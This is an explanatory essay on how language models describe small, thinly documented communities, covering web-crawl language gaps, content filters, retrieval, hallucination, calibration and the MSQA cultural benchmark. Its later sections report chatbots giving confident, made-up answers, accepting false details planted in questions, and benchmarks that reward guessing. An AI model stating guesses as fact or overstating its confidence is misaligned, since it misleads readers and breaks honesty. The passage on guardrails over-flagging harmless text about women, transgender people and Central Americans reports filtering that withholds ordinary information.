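# Language Models as the Default Source on Communities They Barely Observe

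## What it means for a model to describe a community it barely observes

A large language model is a computer program that learns patterns from an enormous amount of text and uses them to produce new text. ChatGPT and other chatbots run on these models. People ask them all kinds of questions, including what a group of people believes, how it buries its dead, and who its musicians are. Silva (2025), in *Grandes Modelos de Linguagem e a Educação das Relações Étnico-Raciais*, asked seven chatbots available in Brazil for a list, suitable for a high-school class, of one Indigenous musician from each Brazilian state. The answers contained frequent errors, according to *O algoritmo que discrimina*, a summary of the study by the Instituto Alana, the Brazilian children's organization that published it.

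We need to test whether language models know some communities poorly, and whether their descriptions are nevertheless becoming the ones people use. Either claim could be true without the other, since a model might know little about a community nobody asks it about, and a model people consult often might be well informed. The problem arises when both are true. A *thinly observed community* is a group about which a model has little text, or text written mostly by outsiders. A *default describer* is the source people consult first, and often the only one they consult, when they want to know about a group.

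The Brazilian case bears mainly on the first claim, and only loosely on small communities. "Indigenous" in Brazil covers several hundred peoples, so errors about the whole category don't show how well a chatbot would describe any one of them. It would probably do worse on a people of a few thousand with no writers online, and might do better on one that anthropologists have visited for a century.

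### An invented community

Consider a hypothetical community of 20,000 people. When someone dies, 60% of families mourn for seven days, 25% for forty days and 14% for a year, and 1% follow a fourth custom. Community members write little online, and a few outsiders wrote most of what the web has about them.

Suppose five such outsiders each saw mourning in one family, picked at random. For each custom, the table shows the chance that at least one of the five saw it.

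| Custom | Share of families | People, if families are equal in size | Chance that at least one of five visitors meets it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Seven days | 60% | 12,000 | 99% |
| Forty days | 25% | 5,000 | 76% |
| A year | 14% | 2,800 | 53% |
| Fourth custom | 1% | 200 | 5% |

The fourth custom would most likely never be written down, and the year of mourning would have about an even chance, even before any AI system was involved. Real visitors do worse than randomly placed ones because they stay with whoever has a spare room or speaks their language. This reduces *coverage*, which is how much of a community's actual variety is present in the material a system draws on. Coverage could be poor even if every sentence the five visitors wrote were true.

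### How a model learns and how it answers

Training begins with text cut into tokens, which are words or pieces of words. Silva lists the usual sources as web pages, conversations, literature, news, scientific writing and code, totaling hundreds of billions to trillions of tokens. Given a stretch of this text, the model assigns a probability to every token that might come next. The training procedure then slightly adjusts the model's parameters (the numbers, often billions of them, that determine its output) to raise the probability of the token that did come next. The penalty for each prediction is −log *p*, where *p* is the probability the model gave to the actual next token. The average penalty is lowest when the model's probabilities match the frequencies in the text.

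The frequencies in the text may differ from those in the community. Suppose nine in ten sentences about mourning in the invented community say it lasts seven days, but only six in ten families mourn for that long. A model that fitted those sentences perfectly would give "seven" a probability of 0.9. When someone asks a question, the software builds the answer one token at a time from such probabilities. Every reader gets seven days if the software always picks the most likely token, and about nine in ten do if it draws at random in proportion to the probabilities.

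Real models do not fit a handful of sentences so neatly. If the five visitors wrote 50,000 tokens in total and the training text has a trillion, the community accounts for one token in twenty million. Much of what the model writes about the community's mourning may come from patterns in text about mourning elsewhere. A model's *parametric knowledge* is what it can state from training alone, without looking anything up. For a thinly observed community, that knowledge may combine a little evidence with a lot of analogy. More text does not necessarily fix this, and Silva points to evidence that negative portrayals of vulnerable groups can increase as the training data grow.

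After pretraining, a model can continue text but does not reliably answer questions. Developers therefore train it further on human preferences. In one common method, people compare two answers to the same question and mark the better one. A second model learns to predict their choices, and the developers then adjust the first model so that its answers score higher on that prediction. These choices provide good information about clarity and tone but very little about the customs of a community of 20,000 people, because a rater who has never heard of the community cannot tell a true answer from a plausible one. Raters may well prefer a fluent paragraph that describes one custom to a hesitant paragraph that describes four. They could also prefer the hesitant paragraph if the developers instruct them to reward an honest "I don't know".

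*Retrieval* means fetching web pages or documents when a user asks a question and answering from them. It can bring in a page that a community member posted last month, and it lets a chatbot link to its sources. But it can only fetch what someone has written, so if the only pages about the invented community are by the five visitors, a search will return those same pages. Silva reports that the chatbots in the Brazilian study used retrieval inconsistently, and that some appeared to use it more for questions about Black and Indigenous people. Perhaps those systems search the web more where their parametric knowledge is weak, though the wording of the questions might also have triggered the searches.

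### Who described communities before

Long before chatbots, outsiders mostly learned about distant peoples from other outsiders. In the nineteenth century, these were missionaries, colonial administrators, traders and travelers. Clifford (1983) points out in *On Ethnographic Authority* that some of them had spent far longer in the field than the professional ethnographers who displaced them, and knew the languages better. The missionary Codrington, who compiled *The Melanesians* (1891) with the help of local translators, believed that real understanding began only after a decade or so. From the 1920s, the university-trained fieldworker became the accepted authority, usually based on a stay of two years or less. E. E. Evans-Pritchard wrote *The Nuer* (1940), a classic study of a people in Sudan, from eleven months of research. He had arrived soon after a punitive military expedition, and the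 people he questioned were suspicious and good at evading him. Encyclopedias and guidebooks passed shortened versions of such accounts to readers who would never read the full studies.

Clifford asks how a few months of awkward conversation could become a book that readers took as the truth about a people. Part of the answer is that the book shows the ethnographer was there, through photographs and the tent among the houses. Clifford sums up the message to the reader as "You are there, because I was there." Grammar also adds authority, because field notes record what a particular person said, while in the finished book the sentence often begins "The Nuer think" instead. Clifford, following the anthropologist Dan Sperber, observes that such sentences have no specified speaker and mix the ethnographer's assertions with those of informants in unknown proportions. In the invented community, "we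 kept seven days for my father" becomes "they mourn for seven days", which leaves out three other customs even though nobody has lied.

Even a careful writer can obscure a person's role this way. Victor Turner learned about the rituals of the Ndembu, in central Africa, through eight months of three-way conversations with a healer, Muchona, and a schoolteacher, Windson Kashinakaji. Turner's essay about these conversations portrays Muchona, and his other work usually presents Kashinakaji as an assistant and translator.

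The people under study also had some control over what ethnographers learned. Dogon authorities in West Africa closely monitored what Marcel Griaule's team learned from them over several decades. In the Philippines, Ilongot hosts kept telling Renato Rosaldo stories of their local history over his objections. Rosaldo wrote them down in boredom and realized only after leaving that they were the real subject of his book. Clifford still calls fieldwork an unusually sensitive method, partly because it forces researchers to learn a language and upsets their expectations.

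Clifford explains how this authority came about, and Alcoff (1991), in *The Problem of Speaking for Others*, asks whether it is legitimate, and in particular whether it is ever valid to speak for people who are unlike oneself or less privileged. In one of Alcoff's opening cases, the author Anne Cameron had written about Native Canadian women in the first person, as if she were one of them. At a book fair in Montreal in 1988, a group of Native Canadian writers asked her to move over on the ground that her books were disempowering for Native authors, not that they were inaccurate. Cameron agreed. Even an accurate book can take the place of a community's own account, so making chatbots more accurate would not by itself answer this objection.

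### Two ways of wronging a knower

The philosopher Miranda Fricker calls the wrongs that people suffer as knowers *epistemic injustice*, and distinguishes two forms. In one of them, testimonial injustice, prejudice leads a hearer to give a speaker less credibility than the speaker deserves (Fricker, 2007, *Testimonial Injustice*). Fricker's example is the trial of Tom Robinson, a Black man in 1930s Alabama, in Harper Lee's novel *To Kill a Mockingbird*. Robinson tells the truth and the evidence supports him, but the all-white jury cannot bring itself to believe him.

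Hermeneutical injustice occurs when a society lacks the shared ideas that some people need to make their experience understood. *Epistemic Injustice* (1000-Word Philosophy, 2020) describes a case that can illustrate this, in which a doctor dismisses a woman's postpartum depression as "baby blues". If neither of them has the concept of such an illness, she cannot explain what is wrong, even to a doctor who wants to listen.

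Khanna and Li (2025), in *Invisible Languages of the LLM Universe*, apply both forms to language models. Their example of the first is a system that processes a question in Swahili less well than the same question in English, in effect treating the Swahili speaker as less worth hearing. For the second, they imagine isiZulu training text that lacks terms for dinosaurs or evolution, so a model can do little to support scientific discussion in isiZulu. Neither example involves a small community, since both languages have millions of speakers. The isiZulu example also concerns what speakers can say about science, whereas the worry about descriptions is how much outsiders can understand of a community's life. A closer example would be a mourning custom whose local name has no English equivalent, so every summary calls it a "funeral".

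Testimonial injustice, the first form, fits models less comfortably than Khanna and Li suggest. Fricker insists that it requires prejudice, so an honest mistake does not count. In one of her examples, a philosopher underrates a colleague's expertise after "a hopelessly careless web search", and she concludes that this is a stupid error but not an injustice. A model that gives the wrong mourning period because it had only five pages to go on seems to make a similar mistake. The pages may be few because of old prejudices about whose customs deserved recording. That would make the history unjust, but it would not make each wrong answer a case of testimonial injustice.

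Fricker's vocabulary applies better to the person who reads the answer. Suppose a reader learns from a chatbot that the community mourns for seven days, then meets a woman who says her family mourns for a year, and concludes that she must be confused. She has lost credibility she was entitled to. If prejudice about people like her contributed to the reader's conclusion, this is testimonial injustice in the full sense. If the reader merely trusts chatbots too much, Fricker would probably call it an error, though the woman is still disbelieved.

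### What changes when a model does the describing

A chatbot's descriptions of these communities, like those in older monographs, still come largely from outsiders. When either one states that "they mourn for seven days," the reader can't tell who is speaking. Khanna and Li, drawing on work by Migge and Schneider, note that commercial language technology still relies on translations and grammars that missionaries produced in the colonial period.

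The plainest difference between an ethnographer and a model is scale. An ethnographer described one people to the readers of one book, while a single model will describe any people anyone asks about, to a larger public than any ethnographer had. Mehdi's *Telling the Stories of Others* opens with a remark by the novelist Chimamanda Ngozi Adichie that power is the ability to tell another person's story and to make it the definitive one. No missionary could make an account definitive alone, but a model that people consult by default might, even if no one intends it.

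Earlier writers also disagreed in public. When a colonial magistrate named Rentoul contradicted Bronisław Malinowski's findings about the Trobriand Islanders' ideas of fatherhood, the dispute ran in the journal *Man*, where readers could see that the findings were contested. A chatbot tends to blend such conflicting accounts into one, which hides the disagreement. Its advantage over a book is that readers can ask it questions, such as whether all families follow a practice it has described. But that helps only if the reader thinks to ask and the model has enough information to answer.

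A chatbot's description of a community has no visible author. In *Writing Culture, Writing Feminism*, Gordon examines the cover of a well-known volume that Clifford co-edited, which shows a white ethnographer writing in India while a dark-skinned man behind him looks on. Gordon objects to who is doing the writing, but a chatbot's reader has no such picture to examine. Godfrey Lienhardt's book on the Dinka of Sudan opens by stating that it is based on two years' work between 1947 and 1950, which a skeptical reader can take into account. According to Alana, the chatbots in the Brazilian study did not show where their information came from. Links to retrieved pages would partly solve this problem, provided that readers open them.

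An author can also step aside, as Cameron did. Townsend and Lupin describe people whom others treat as a group's spokesperson even though neither they nor the group accept the role. Others may continue to do so however often these people deny it. A chatbot could end up in much the same position. Its makers may never have offered it as an authority on anybody's mourning customs, but readers may still treat it as one despite a disclaimer.

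Fricker describes a human in a similar predicament, an overburdened family doctor whose patients ask questions that only a specialist could answer properly. The patients think the doctor knows more than the doctor does, and the doctor answers as well as possible because they have nobody else to ask. Many people who ask a chatbot about a small community are in the patients' position. Without the chatbot they might have found nothing, and a partly wrong answer may be better than that. But the doctor knows that the questions are beyond their expertise, and experiments are needed to find out whether a language model can detect anything comparable about itself.

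## What reaches a model about a small community

A model can learn how a community mourns only if somebody has written the custom down and put it online. The page has to be reachable by a crawler, a program that follows links and saves copies of pages. It also has to be in a language that the sorting software recognizes and in words that a filter lets through. Material is lost at each step. Retrieval can recover some of what is online if the search engine ranks it high enough.

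A community's record on the web can be thin for three reasons. People may pass on what they know by talking, so little is written down. They may write plenty, but in places crawlers don't reach, such as group chats and parish newsletters. Or the community may have decided to withhold information from outsiders, much as the Dogon authorities controlled what Griaule's team learned. Counting web pages doesn't distinguish these cases, though they call for different responses. Funding recordings of elders helps in the first case, and a better crawler helps in the second. Either could do harm in the third, where the community has its own rules about who may share what.

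### From speech to web pages

Khanna and Li tried to measure how far the online presence of the world's 7,613 living languages falls short of their use offline. They measured offline use by combining the number of first-language speakers with a rating of how well parents pass the language to their children, and online presence by combining counts of web pages, Wikipedia articles, archive entries, and datasets and models that AI developers share. About 36% of the languages scored below the median on both scales. Another 27%, roughly 2,000 languages, scored above the median offline but below it online. Khanna and Li describe these 2,000 as having millions of speakers, but their method cannot establish this, because a language only had to rank in the upper half of a list of mostly small languages. Their counts also leave out private messages, as they point out, so a language that people write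 all day on WhatsApp could appear unused online.

The languages in the opposite group, 6% of the total, have a good deal of online text but a shrinking number of speakers. Clergy, scholars and heritage enthusiasts may write much of that text. If so, a model trained on plenty of it could still learn little about how most of the community lives today.

Most language model developers use data from Common Crawl, a nonprofit that publishes a new sample of the public web nearly every month. *M-GATE* (Burkert, Peljak-Łapińska and Zelený, 2026) lists the share of pages in each of 30 languages in the March 2026 crawl. The last column of the table combines the paper's shares and speaker numbers with the 1.97 billion pages that Common Crawl reported for that month. Its figures are rough for the smallest languages, because their shares are given to only one significant digit.

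| Language | Speakers (millions) | Share of crawled pages | Pages per 1,000 speakers |
|---|---|---|---|
| English | 1,500 or more | 41.06% | 540 |
| German | 135 | 5.98% | 870 |
| Basque | 0.75 | 0.049% | 1,300 |
| Icelandic | 0.37 | 0.038% | 2,000 |
| Tamil | 85 | 0.049% | 11 |
| Tagalog | 80 | 0.010% | 2 |
| Kinyarwanda | 13 | 0.003% | 5 |
| Fijian | 0.35 | 0.0001% | 6 |

Icelandic and Fijian have about the same number of speakers, yet the crawl held nearly 400 times as many pages in Icelandic. So a small population does not by itself mean few pages. Khanna and Li credit decades of institutional investment for the strong online presence of small European languages. A people of 20,000 would have about 40,000 pages at the Icelandic rate of pages per speaker, and about 110 at the Fijian rate. Fijian is also a national language, so a people without state support would probably have even fewer.

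The amount of text in a community's language doesn't always reflect how much its members write. An Indigenous musician in Brazil who posts in Portuguese adds to the Portuguese total, so a people's own language can be nearly absent from the web while its members write a lot. Text in a local language can also come from outsiders, as when missionaries translate the Bible.

Even estimates of English's share of the web depend heavily on the method. W3Techs' *Historical trends in the usage statistics of content languages for websites* (2026) puts English at 49.5% of websites in August 2026, while OBDILCI's *WWW State of Multilingualism* (2026) puts it at about 20% of all web pages. OBDILCI also puts Tagalog at 0.76% of pages, about 76 times its share in Common Crawl. If that is roughly right, the crawler misses a great deal of Tagalog. But OBDILCI derives some of its figures from estimates, so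 the gap may partly reflect its method.

### From web pages to training text

*Selecting Language Models for Social Science* (2026) points out that Common Crawl does not include pages that require a login, which leaves out a lot of social media. If a community's members post mainly in a closed Facebook group, that could be most of what they write. Publishers can also ask to be left out, and Common Crawl publishes a list of the legal requests it has received. A community that deliberately keeps its knowledge offline has no reason to appear on that list.

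Vaughan, an engineer at Common Crawl, reports that 67 volunteers had helped add more than 4,700 non-English addresses to the list from which the crawler starts. That is very few compared with the roughly two billion pages in each crawl, although one good address can lead the crawler to many others.

Software then has to identify the language of each page. The detector that Common Crawl uses can identify only 160 languages, so it can't correctly label pages in thousands of the languages that Khanna and Li studied. *CommonLID* (Ortiz Suarez, Burchell and colleagues, 2026) tested eight popular detectors on web text in 109 languages that volunteers, mostly native speakers, had labeled line by line. No detector did well on every kind of text, and for many languages the usual tests, which rely on clean text, had overstated the detectors' accuracy on web pages. The test probably still misses the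 worst cases, since volunteers could only label pages that an existing detector had found.

For many small languages, the only large body of text a language detector can learn from is religious, often a Bible translation. Ortiz Suarez and colleagues cite evidence that one widely used detector, GlotLID, favors religious text when it sorts web pages. It may therefore recognize a gospel translation but miss a page of burial songs in the same language. This would be another way missionary translations shape language technology.

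The text that developers choose for training can be more lopsided than the crawl. *Reflections and New Directions for Human-Centered Large Language Models* (2026) gives an older example, the multilingual corpus mC4, which held 2.7 trillion tokens of English and only 600,000 of Javanese. Javanese has more than 69 million speakers, so that is less than one token per hundred speakers. English-only datasets make up 57.4% of the total volume on Hugging Face, a site where developers share training material, according to *How Hyper-Datafication Impacts the Sustainability Costs in Frontier AI* (2026), although English speakers are only 18.5% of the world's population.

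Developers rarely publish how much of their training data is in each language. According to *What Carries Forward?* (2026), Meta described the training mix for Llama 3.1 only in broad categories, including 8% "multilingual" text, with no breakdown by language. In *Toward LLMs Beyond English-Centric Development*, Takase and Honda (2026) estimated language shares by having each model generate 100,000 passages without a prompt and counting the languages, assuming that unprompted output roughly reflects the training data. For Llama 2, whose training documents were about 90% English, the method ranked languages in much the same order as Meta's published figures. The results suggested that all the openly available models they compared were trained on a larger share of English than the roughly 40% in Common Crawl.

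Takase and Honda also examined how the imbalance affects performance. On Japanese versions of general tests, such as school mathematics, models improved as total training grew, whatever the language. On questions about Japan itself, scores rose with the logarithm of the amount of training on Japanese text. On one such set of questions, a model with 3 billion parameters trained on a lot of Japanese scored 52, while a model ten times its size trained mostly on English and Chinese scored 27. So models that get better in general won't necessarily learn more about a particular community.

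Because the relationship is logarithmic, each tenfold increase in text brings the same gain, so going from ten pages to a hundred would help as much as going from a million to ten million. If that held for a people of 20,000, a few dozen good pages could help a lot. But Takase and Honda fitted their line to one of the best-represented languages on the web, and it may not extend down to ten pages.

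### What the filters take out

Before training, developers also remove text they consider harmful. The crudest filter removes any text that contains a word on a forbidden list, whatever the subject. Other filters are small models that score text for toxicity. After training, a separate model called a *guardrail* checks questions and answers for unsafe content and can block material that the earlier filters let through.

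In *Epistemic Injustice in Language Models*, Stranisci, Pranav and colleagues (2026) examined whether content filters and guardrails flag mentions of some groups more often than others. They took sentences from 102,727 English documents in a 2024 Common Crawl snapshot. Each sentence mentions a gender or a nationality, either directly or by naming a person whose gender and birthplace are recorded in the Wikidata database. They ran four filters on the sentences (a list of slurs, a list of sexual words, and the toxicity classifiers Dolma and HateBERT) and three guardrails (Meta's Llama Guard, Alibaba's Qwen3Guard and the research model MD-Judge). The table gives the percentage of sentences about each group that each tool flagged.

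| Tool | Men | Women | Cisgender people | Transgender people | Central Americans |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Slur list | 6.0 | 6.0 | 5.7 | 3.5 | 0.2 |
| Sexual word list | 47.3 | 61.4 | 48.5 | 76.8 | 99.3 |
| Dolma | 23.5 | 25.5 | 23.0 | 20.5 | 8.1 |
| HateBERT | 0.1 | 0.2 | 0.1 | 0.1 | 0.4 |
| Llama Guard | 19.4 | 30.1 | 21.5 | 38.1 | 95.9 |
| MD-Judge | 31.3 | 43.3 | 33.0 | 48.1 | 65.9 |
| Qwen3Guard | 42.1 | 56.5 | 43.6 | 68.3 | 98.7 |

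The sexual word list and the three guardrails flagged sentences about transgender people roughly 1.5 to 1.8 times as often as those about cisgender people, and sentences about women roughly 1.3 to 1.6 times as often as those about men. The largest gap was for Central Americans. Llama Guard flagged 95.9% of sentences about them, compared with 26.2% for the other regions combined and 6.5% for Western Europe.

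These percentages cover only the 72,659 sentences that at least one of the four filters flagged, so they don't show what share of all sentences about a group was removed. If the filters flagged 20 of 1,000 sentences about Central Americans, all for sexual words, the sexual word list would score 100% in the table, although the filters had removed only 2% of the sentences. The comparison also doesn't control for what the sentences are about. If many of the flagged sentences about Central Americans came from pornography or escort advertisements, the filters may have reacted to that material and not to the nationality. That would still be bad for Central Americans, but it would need a different remedy.

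Stranisci and colleagues conclude that all the filters and guardrails over-flag marginalized groups. Their results support this much better for the guardrails and the sexual word list than for the other three filters. For example, the slur list flagged transgender people less often than cisgender people, and Dolma flagged Central Americans less often than most other groups.

Two linguistics students read 500 of the sentences and decided whether they would remove each one, to test whether people would agree with the tools. They would have kept 88.5% of what the filters flagged and 91.3% of what the guardrails flagged. One sentence they would have kept, which Dolma had marked as toxic, describes how to examine a wart. Their most common reason for keeping a sentence was that it held practical information. The two students made the same decision 85% of the time, which is only moderate agreement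 after allowing for chance. The sample deliberately included many sentences on which the filters and guardrails disagreed, so the share of mistakes among everything the tools flag may well be lower.

The audit covered English text and whole nationalities, so it has no figures for communities within a country. Filtering could well hurt small communities more, because fewer pages describe their customs. Suppose a filter wrongly removes one page in five at random. A custom described on only one page would have a one-in-five chance of disappearing, compared with about one in ten million for a custom described on ten pages. Real filters don't remove pages at random, and one may remove a page on how families wash the body before burial because of the words that make it informative.

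### Whether live search repairs the gap

Retrieval sometimes improves answers to questions about culture, but it brings back a community's own pages only if the system picks them. Kerche, Hafner and colleagues (2026), in *Web search in Latin America*, compared the sources that chatbots and ordinary search engines choose. They wrote questions about 1,901 news events from April and May 2025 in nine countries and sent them to Google, Bing, Yahoo and four language models with web search. They asked each question in English and in the local language, from the United States and from the country concerned where the system allowed it. They define a local user as someone who asks in the local language from inside the country, and a foreigner as someone who asks in English from the United States.

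One measure is the share of news outlets based in the country where the event took place. For local users, that share was only 41.3% on the search engines. All four language models returned a smaller share, by 3.6 percentage points for GPT-4o mini and 11.6 for Perplexity. So most of the shortfall in domestic outlets was already present in the search results, and the chatbots made it somewhat worse. For foreign users, some models returned a larger share of domestic news than the search engines and some a smaller one.

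Their other measure captures how often a system relies on the same outlets. If *C* is the probability that two outlets, picked from two random answers, are the same, the effective number of outlets is 1/*C*, so a system that drew evenly on 100 outlets would score 100. For foreigners asking about events in a given country, every language model scored lower than the search engines. For local users, Grok and Claude drew on a wider range than the search engines did, and GPT-4o mini and Perplexity on a narrower one. But the search engines' scores were easier to exceed for local users, averaging 42 fewer effective outlets than for foreigners.

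Domestic outlets supplied more than half of the news on average in only two of the nine countries, Brazil and Argentina. The domestic share was generally higher in countries with more websites registered under their own domain, such as .br for Brazil.

The study has limits that matter for small communities. Two of the four models date from 2024, and current ones may search better. The study also excluded any event with fewer than five mentions in its news database, which would leave out most of what happens in a village. It counts a São Paulo newspaper as a "domestic" source on an Amazonian village, even if the paper's reporter knows the village no better than one from Madrid would.

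*Evaluating Commercial AI Chatbots as News Intermediaries* (Suzgun, Shen and colleagues, 2026) tested how accurately chatbots answer questions about the day's news. On each of 14 days in February 2026, the researchers turned that day's articles from six BBC services, in English, French, Arabic, Hindi, Russian and Turkish, into multiple-choice questions. Six chatbots answered all 2,100 questions with web search switched on. Gemini 3 Flash got 95.6% right, Grok 4 95.0%, Gemini 3 Pro 93.7%, Claude 4.5 Sonnet 90.4% and GPT-5 85.0%. GPT-4o mini, an older and smaller model, got 69.0%. These are high scores for events only hours old, but the multiple-choice format helped. When the researchers removed the answer options from a later day's questions, accuracy fell by about 16 points.

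Accuracy was 79.3% in the Hindi service and between 88.9% and 91.3% in the other five. Every chatbot did worst in Hindi, a language with hundreds of millions of speakers. The chatbots wrote fluent Hindi, and their errors came mostly from the sources they found. For Hindi questions, they cited English Wikipedia more often than any Hindi news outlet. In one case, a BBC Hindi article gave India's share of the world's merchant sailors as 7%, while English-language shipping sources gave 10–12% for a different scope and period. The chatbots found the English sources and answered from them. Suzgun and colleagues call such answers "smart wrong" because they are faithful to a real source, but the wrong one.

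Across all six services, over 70% of errors arose because the chatbot found nothing relevant or found a related source with different details. Many errors came from questions about local incidents and little-known people, which in Hindi often concerned villages. Part of the Hindi gap arose because BBC Hindi carries more local news, which is harder for chatbots in any language. The researchers also sent all queries from servers in the United States, which may have pushed English pages up the rankings. They consider poor indexing of Hindi pages the more important cause.

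The results probably overstate how well chatbots handle questions about small communities. The BBC is among the best-indexed news organizations in the world, and other outlets often report the same facts, so a chatbot can get the answer without the original article. If a village newsletter is the only source, a chatbot that misses it can't find the answer elsewhere.

People who know little about a community may also ask questions that contain a mistake. Suzgun and colleagues tested this with English questions about North American news, each containing a false detail. The four chatbots they tried scored between 88% and 96% on ordinary questions, but between 19% and 70% on these. GPT-5 accepted the false detail 64% of the time. A reader who asks why the invented community mourns for three days might likewise get a thoughtful explanation of a custom that nobody there follows.

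### More pages from the same point of view

Suppose a travel magazine, two tour operators and an encyclopedia retell what the five visitors saw in the invented community, and others copy them, until a hundred pages describe its mourning. The subject would appear far more often in a model's training data, and a search would return many results, but all hundred pages would still be based on the same five families. If none of those families mourned for a year, the retelling could not add that custom, and it would make the seven days of mourning look better documented than they are.

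New visitors would help more than new copies. If fifty more people each stayed with a randomly chosen family, they would almost certainly encounter the year of mourning and would have about a 40% chance of encountering the rare fourth custom. But they would still arrive with their own questions. How long people mourn is easy for a stranger to ask about and compare with other places. A daughter writing about her father's death might care more about which relatives came, who was allowed to cook, or whether a year is too long for her children. Her account need not contradict the visitors' pages, so a fact-checker could approve them all without noticing that hers was missing. Rosaldo nearly missed his Ilongot hosts' stories in the same way.

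Outsiders' pages can be very good, and a stranger may record a quarrel that members would rather hide. Members' pages have a point of view too, and fifty pages by one priest would leave out most of the community. Covering it takes many different writers, including members who disagree with one another. Developers cannot tell from the language shares whether they have that range of writers, because a page in Fijian gets the same label whether a Fijian grandmother or a foreign missionary wrote it.

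## Wrong answers given with high confidence

A model whose only source on the invented community is the five visitors' notes will describe it as fluently as it describes France. It learned to write fluently from trillions of tokens on many subjects, even though only a few pages were about this community. A reader therefore can't tell from the prose how much the model has read about the community.

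### Why thin knowledge still produces a specific answer

Suppose someone asks a chatbot how long the community mourns. Web pages that raise this question usually answer it with a number, because people who don't know a community's mourning period rarely write about it. The model, relying mostly on text about other communities, might give "seven" a probability of 0.3, "forty" 0.25 and "three" 0.2, and spread the rest over other numbers. If the software picks "seven", the reader sees "They mourn for seven days", the same sentence they would see if the probability had been 0.9.

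Asking a model the same question again can show that it was guessing. *Why language models hallucinate* describes an open model that was asked for the birthday of the computer scientist Adam Tauman Kalai and told to answer only if it knew. In three attempts it gave July 3, June 15 and January 1, all wrong, since Kalai's birthday is in autumn.

Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations*, attribute such *hallucinations* (confident, plausible falsehoods) partly to pretraining and partly to the tests developers use to compare models. For pretraining, their supplement uses an estimate that originated with the mathematicians I. J. Good and Alan Turing. In a random sample, the share of items that occur exactly once roughly equals the chance that the next item will be new. If the model's training data includes 200 statements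 about the invented community and 120 of them appear only once, about 60% of further statements of the same kind would be new to the model. For France the share would be far lower, because thousands of pages repeat the facts people usually ask about.

The estimate assumes that the statements are independent, so copying distorts it. Once travel sites have repeated every statement, the estimate falls to zero, even though the copies add no new information.

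Common tests reward guessing. If a right answer earns a point and anything else earns nothing, a guess with a 10% chance of being right earns 0.1 points on average, and "I don't know" earns none. If wrong answers lost a point, the same guess would lose 0.8 points on average. Developers who choose the version of a model that scores highest on tests without that penalty will tend to choose one that guesses. This applies to any subject, but it matters more for communities that models barely observe, because more of the answers about them are guesses.

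### Comparing confidence with accuracy

*Calibration* is the agreement between a model's stated confidence and the share of its answers that are right. If a well-calibrated model reports 70% confidence in each of 100 answers, about 70 will be right. To measure calibration, researchers usually ask a model for a confidence score with every answer, sort the answers into bins by score, and compare the confidence in each bin with the accuracy. If a model gave 100 answers at 95% confidence and 40 are right, the gap between confidence and accuracy is 55 percentage points.

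*Expected calibration error* (ECE) is the average gap across all the bins, with each bin counting in proportion to the number of answers in it:

ECE = Σ (*n*ₖ / *n*) × |*a*ₖ − *c*ₖ|

Here *n*ₖ is the number of answers in bin *k*, *n* is the total number of answers, *a*ₖ is the percentage of answers in the bin that are right, and *c*ₖ is their average confidence. Suppose the same model also gave 300 answers at 65% confidence, and 180 of them (60%) were right. That bin has a gap of 5 points, so the error over both bins is (100 × 55 + 300 × 5) / 400 = 17.5 points.

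A low calibration error doesn't guarantee that confidence scores are useful. A model that reported 40% confidence in every answer and got 40% of them right would have a calibration error of zero, but its scores wouldn't help a reader tell the right answers from the wrong ones. The model also generates its scores as text, the same way it generates its answers, so a stated "95%" may not match the probabilities behind the answer.

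### Local questions in eleven languages

*MSQA* (Chen, Huang and colleagues, July 2026) tested 21 models on 1,064 questions about local culture in English, Chinese, Portuguese, Thai, Russian, Korean, French, Japanese, Malay, Indonesian and Spanish. Native speakers wrote the questions from sources in each language, including legal databases, regional forums and folklore sites. Many other multilingual tests translate English questions, so a model can do well on them using what it learned from English text. An audit of MSQA found direct English evidence for only 43 of the 913 non-English questions. Each question has one short answer that was established by the end of 2023 and does not change over time.

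Every model answered every question five times, in the question's own language. Gemini 3.1 Pro judged each answer against the reference answer and marked it as right, wrong or no definite answer. Chen and colleagues ranked the models by an F score, which is the harmonic mean of the percentage of all questions that a model got right and the percentage it got right among those it tried to answer. The table shows the seven leading models and the lowest-ranked one.

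| Model | Right (%) | No definite answer (%) | Wrong (%) | F score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 67.9 | 2.6 | 29.6 | 68.7 |
| GPT-5.5 | 55.1 | 1.7 | 43.2 | 55.6 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 48.1 | 17.8 | 34.1 | 52.8 |
| GPT-5.4 | 50.1 | 3.4 | 46.6 | 50.9 |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 50.4 | 1.6 | 48.0 | 50.8 |
| Seed 2.1 Pro | 49.7 | 2.8 | 47.6 | 50.4 |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 39.5 | 38.8 | 21.7 | 49.0 |
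| MiniMax M2.5 | 24.9 | 9.8 | 65.3 | 26.2 |

In a separate test, Chen and colleagues asked models for a confidence score from 0 to 100 with each answer. Most models were right only 20% to 50% of the time when they reported more than 90% confidence. The expected calibration error was 39.1 points for Gemini 3.1 Pro and 68.2 for Qwen3-Next. Chen and colleagues single out GPT-5.2 as reasonably calibrated, but its error was still 34.1 points. They may have inflated the confidence scores by telling each model that it was a cultural expert with encyclopedic knowledge, although they also told it not to overstate what it knew.

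The confidence results don't fit the main results exactly. Gemini 3.1 Pro got 67.9% right in the main test, so overconfidence alone could produce an error of at most 32.1 points, even if the model claimed 100% confidence every time. Perhaps it got fewer answers right in the confidence test, or was underconfident about some answers.

Nearly half of the wrong answers (47.3%) mixed up customs, beliefs or symbols. Typically the model had the right region or topic but named a better-known custom instead of the local one, as one would expect if it was filling a gap by analogy. Another 21.1% confused historical events or dates, and 19.0% missed a local term or idiom. One question that models got wrong, similar to the mourning example, was how many times the Murut Kolor, in Borneo, strike the *taliwi* gong at the end of a man's funeral, and how many times for a woman's. A model can easily produce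 two plausible numbers without having read anything about the Murut Kolor.

Web search helped only a little. With the same search system, GPT-5.2 and Doubao 2.0 Lite gained four to five points, while DeepSeek V3.2 stayed at 18.5%. In a related comparison, search raised the score from 21.1 to 25.9, while translating the question into English without search raised it to 25.5. Suzgun and colleagues found much higher accuracy with search, but their questions came from BBC articles, which are far easier to find than a page about a village gong. Chen and colleagues tested only a few models with search and could not connect Gemini 3.1 Pro to their system.

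MSQA is deliberately hard, so its error rates don't show how often chatbots are wrong about culture in ordinary use. Question writers could test their questions on GPT, DeepSeek and Doubao models. Reviewers rechecked questions that models from these three families had usually answered correctly, and could revise or replace them. This may have helped Gemini and Claude in the ranking, because the questions weren't selected to be hard for them.

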